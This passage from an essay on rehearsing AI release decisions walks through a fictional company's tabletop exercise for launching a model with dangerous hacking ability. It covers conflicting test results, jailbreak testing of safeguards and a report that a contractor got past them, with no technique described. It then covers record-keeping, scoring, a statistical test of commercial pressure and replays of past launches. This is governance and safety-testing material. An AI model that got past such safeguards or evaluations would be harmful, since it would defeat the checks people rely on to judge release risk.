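The late result comes from ten attempts with the version that Larkfield will release, three of which succeeded. The figure is based on a real result reported by Epoch AI, in which Mythos Preview completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. Three in ten is over Larkfield's threshold, but the confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent. Combining the two tests, as somebody may suggest, would put Plover back under the threshold at 9 in 50, or 18 per cent, but it would include results from a version that Larkfield is not releasing.

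The group learns of the rival's launch from a news story that calls the new model "comparable" to Plover but has no information about hacking ability. A careful group will notice the omission and call the board member as soon as anyone argues that Plover would add little danger to what is already available.

Before the session, the facilitator privately asks the junior evaluator to object that the outside testers tried to break the safeguards with short tasks, while Plover is most dangerous on long ones. Anthropic acknowledged a similar weakness in one of its jailbreak tests of Fable 5, whose tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks. Observers record whether anyone addresses her reason and whether anyone tells her how to take the matter further. A real company should have a way to do so. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one of the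 executives who can receive a report does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The engineers' offer is the most tempting inject, because it lets the launch go ahead. They can widen the classifiers by morning so that about 5 per cent of sessions go to an older model. Fable 5 worked in much the same way, but Anthropic had spent months improving its safeguards and had doubled the number of people working on them in the final month. Nobody will have tested Larkfield's version, and it does not address the evaluator's point about long tasks.

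At 16:05, the official calls the chief executive. A contractor has got past Plover's safeguards, the official cannot share the report, and the government wants an answer by 16:30. The group needs to find out what the technique lets a user do and whether weaker models can do the same. Anthropic has since proposed rating a jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could discover it. The facilitator should withhold this list until the debrief, to see which criteria the group thinks of on its own.

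The general counsel warns that if an order follows the call, some of the engineers who would have to repair the safeguards may lose access to the model. The government treats giving a foreign national access to a model as exporting it, even inside the United States and even if the person works for the developer (Fortune, 2026). Some executives will want to agree to the postponement at once to avoid a fight with the government. That may be sensible, but the record should then give that reason and not present the postponement as a judgement about safety.

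If the group has already decided to hold by then, the call makes no sense as written. In the alternative version, the official asks Larkfield to promise in writing not to release Plover for 30 days.

### What the record should contain

Suppose that the chief executive accepts the engineers' offer, declines the government's request and launches on time. A sound record of that decision might read:

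The decision at 16:30 was to release the current version of Plover at 09:00 the next day with the wider safeguards. The evidence for release was 6 successes in 40 attempts on an earlier version and 600 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. The evidence against was 3 successes in 10 on the release version, partial progress towards a universal jailbreak, and the lack of long-task tests. The company did not know whether Plover was over the threshold, whether the wider safeguards worked, or what the government's contractor had found. It rejected a delay until Monday because its largest customer was starting work the next day. The junior evaluator opposed release until somebody tested the safeguards on long tasks, and she did not accept the reply that the wider safeguards should catch most such tasks. The chief executive accepted the risk. The company will withdraw Plover if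 Monday's repeat gives 9 or more successes in 40 or if anyone reports a universal jailbreak, and the head of security can withdraw it without further approval.

Many readers will think this decision is wrong, and they can see why from the record. The reply to the objection is weak, and the reason for rejecting the delay is purely commercial. A vaguer record, such as "the group discussed the test results and was comfortable proceeding", would have hidden both problems. This record also commits the company to something it can check on Monday.

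### Scoring the afternoon and writing up a finding

The observers scored the process against 12 steps they had listed in advance, such as passing on the late result within ten minutes. The group completed eight, or 67 per cent, but the four failures are more useful to Larkfield than the score. The head of evaluations held on to the late result for 35 minutes. Nobody noticed before the vote that the tests had used different versions, nobody called the board member when the head of product relied on the rival's launch, and nobody told the evaluator how to take her objection further.

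For the judgement score, eight outside experts read the same material the group had up to 16:30. Seven would have restricted the release or waited until Monday, so the group has to explain why it disagreed. The chief executive put the chance of serious harm at 4 per cent and thought such harm would be 50 times as bad as a needless hold. By his own figures, he should have held the release, even if the rival's launch means that holding would prevent only half the harm.

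The adjudicator's 11 in 40 does not count against the group, but the failure to ask which version the testers had used does.

The first entry in the after-action report might read:

The head of evaluations received the late result at 14:10 but didn't tell the chief executive until 14:45 because she wanted to check it first. By 30 April, the head of safety will introduce a rule that any new result on a release version must reach the chief executive within ten minutes, marked "unchecked" if necessary. In June, on a day that only the board secretary knows, a different member of the evaluations team will receive a late result about biology. The board secretary will time how long it takes to reach the chief executive and close the item only if it arrives within ten minutes.

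She wanted to check the result before reporting it, which is normally good practice, so a reminder to communicate faster would probably have changed nothing.

### Testing the effect of commercial pressure

An organiser with more than one team could turn the same afternoon into an experiment. Every team gets the same test report, policy and injects, but the organiser draws lots to decide which of two launch memos each team gets. In the low-pressure memo, Larkfield has announced nothing and has enough money for three years. In the high-pressure memo, the launch date is public, the largest customer will leave if it slips, and a rival has been ahead for two months. Whoever marks the decisions doesn't know which memo a team had.

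Suppose that 16 teams take part, with these results:

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High pressure | 2 | 6 | 8 |

This looks like a striking effect, since three-quarters of the teams held in one group and only a quarter in the other. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If pressure made no difference, the eight teams that held could have been any eight of the 16, and there are 12,870 ways to choose them. In 849 of these, at least six come from the low-pressure group, and in another 849 at most two do:

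> p = (849 + 849) ÷ 12,870 = 0.13

A gap this large would therefore appear about one time in eight even if pressure had no effect, which is well above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. The result is also fragile. If one more low-pressure team had held, p would have been 0.04, and the organiser might have reported that pressure had an effect.

The experiment is too small. Even if pressure cut the share of teams that hold from 75 to 25 per cent, eight teams in each group would give a significant result only about 40 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take nearly 40 teams. No single developer has that many leadership teams, but several companies could contribute deputies and former executives.

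An easier improvement is to have everyone write down a choice and a probability before any discussion. With six people in each team, the organiser would get 96 answers that nobody else in the room had influenced. These answers could show how pressure affects individuals, but not how it affects a discussion among them.

The probabilities would also help with the harder problem that releasing under pressure may be rational. If a delay really is worse under pressure, the team should require a higher probability of harm before holding. When harm is 50 times as bad as a needless hold, the team should hold if the probability of harm is above about 2 per cent. If a needless hold becomes twice as bad, that limit rises to about 3.8 per cent. A team that puts the probability at 3 per cent can therefore hold in one condition and release in the other without contradicting itself.

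Pressure should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, though, because the customer's plans don't affect what Plover can do. If people who read the high-pressure memo see less danger in the same test report, commercial pressure is distorting how they read evidence. A company should worry about that much more than a difference in the number of holds.

### Practical objections

Larkfield's seven participants would spend a total of about 32 hours on this exercise, and other people would need weeks to prepare it. That time is hard to justify with evidence, because no study has shown that rehearsal improves this kind of decision. But the participants would spend much of the afternoon reading a test report and a policy they need to understand anyway. A company could try the exercise once and count the changes it would not otherwise have made. If two sessions in a row produce no such changes,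 the company should make the sessions harder or stop holding them.

A leaked rehearsal packet could embarrass the company even though it contains no secrets about a real model. An email about a dangerous result that executives appear to ignore would look terrible in a newspaper. Each page and message should therefore carry the word "exercise" and a fictional model name. Anthropic undertakes to share its real, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a company that can manage this can probably protect a rehearsal.

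The lawyers' concern about creating evidence for a future lawsuit is harder to answer. Using fictional facts helps a little, since nobody can accuse executives of ignoring a danger that never existed. But a rehearsal may also expose a real fault, such as a policy that does not specify which version to test, and the company is in a worse legal position if it knows about the fault and does not fix it. The only good protection is to fix it quickly. A company that does not expect to do so may be legally safer without the rehearsal, but skipping it would not make customers any safer.

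The strongest practical objection to rehearsals is the pace of releases. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its next-best model was Opus 4.6. Nine weeks later it was releasing Fable 5, and the older model behind it was Opus 4.8. Nobody can prepare a half-day exercise for every launch at that rate. The full exercise makes sense before a new kind of decision, such as the first general release of an ability the company had previously restricted. For other launches, the chair could add 20 minutes to the ordinary release meeting, introduce one fictional late result and ask for a decision. When launches are only weeks apart, the deadline for fixing the fault found in the last rehearsal should fall before the next launch.

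Nobody can script an unprecedented danger, but a group can practise deciding whether to restrict a release when its policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's leaders made such a decision when they restricted Mythos Preview because the model could do things that worried them. Larkfield could use a second scenario in which Plover passes every threshold in the policy but still does something that alarms the testers. The exercise would show whether anyone feels entitled to stop a launch when no rule requires it. It could not show whether they had recognised the right danger, and the outside experts might miss it too.

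Finally, a company could use rehearsals mainly for publicity. "Our leadership team regularly rehearses difficult release decisions" would sound good in a safety report, but it would be true even if the executives approved the launch in every rehearsal. Outsiders can ask who chose the scenario and whether any session has ended in a hold, and the answers would at least give them something to check.

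*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should be ready to refuse a release, but also that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. A rehearsal cannot answer that broader criticism. Larkfield's executives could follow their 20 per cent threshold perfectly, and the public would still have had no say in choosing it. The company could invite an outsider to argue for a lower threshold during the exercise, but it could still ignore them.

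### Replaying past decisions

An organiser could also replay a real AI release, using a disguised file like those suggested earlier for shuttle launches and drug approvals. A file on Fable 5, for example, would stop on 8 June. It would include the 1,000 hours of testing, the institute's partial progress and the unclear judgement about biology, but not the government's order. The evidence would be realistically untidy, and nobody could accuse the writer of rigging it.

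Disguising the file is difficult because everyone at an AI company will recognise Fable 5, even with the names changed. The organiser may have to move the danger from hacking to another field, or use a launch from the company's own past that the current executives had no part in. Participants should say at the end whether they recognised the case, and the organiser should set aside the answers of those who did.

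The outcome also doesn't show whether the release decision was right. Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks, but people who think the government overreacted will not accept this as proof that Anthropic should have held the model back. It is better to ask participants for checkable predictions, such as the probability that someone will report a way past the safeguards within a week. The organiser can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The event happened for Fable 5, so a participant who wrote 5 per cent would score 0.90 and one who wrote 40 per cent would score 0.36.

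Replays are biased towards releases, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. People also remember the releases that went wrong, so executives who rehearsed only famous cases would learn to expect disaster every time. The organiser should draw cases at random from a full list of past launches, even though most of them will be uneventful.
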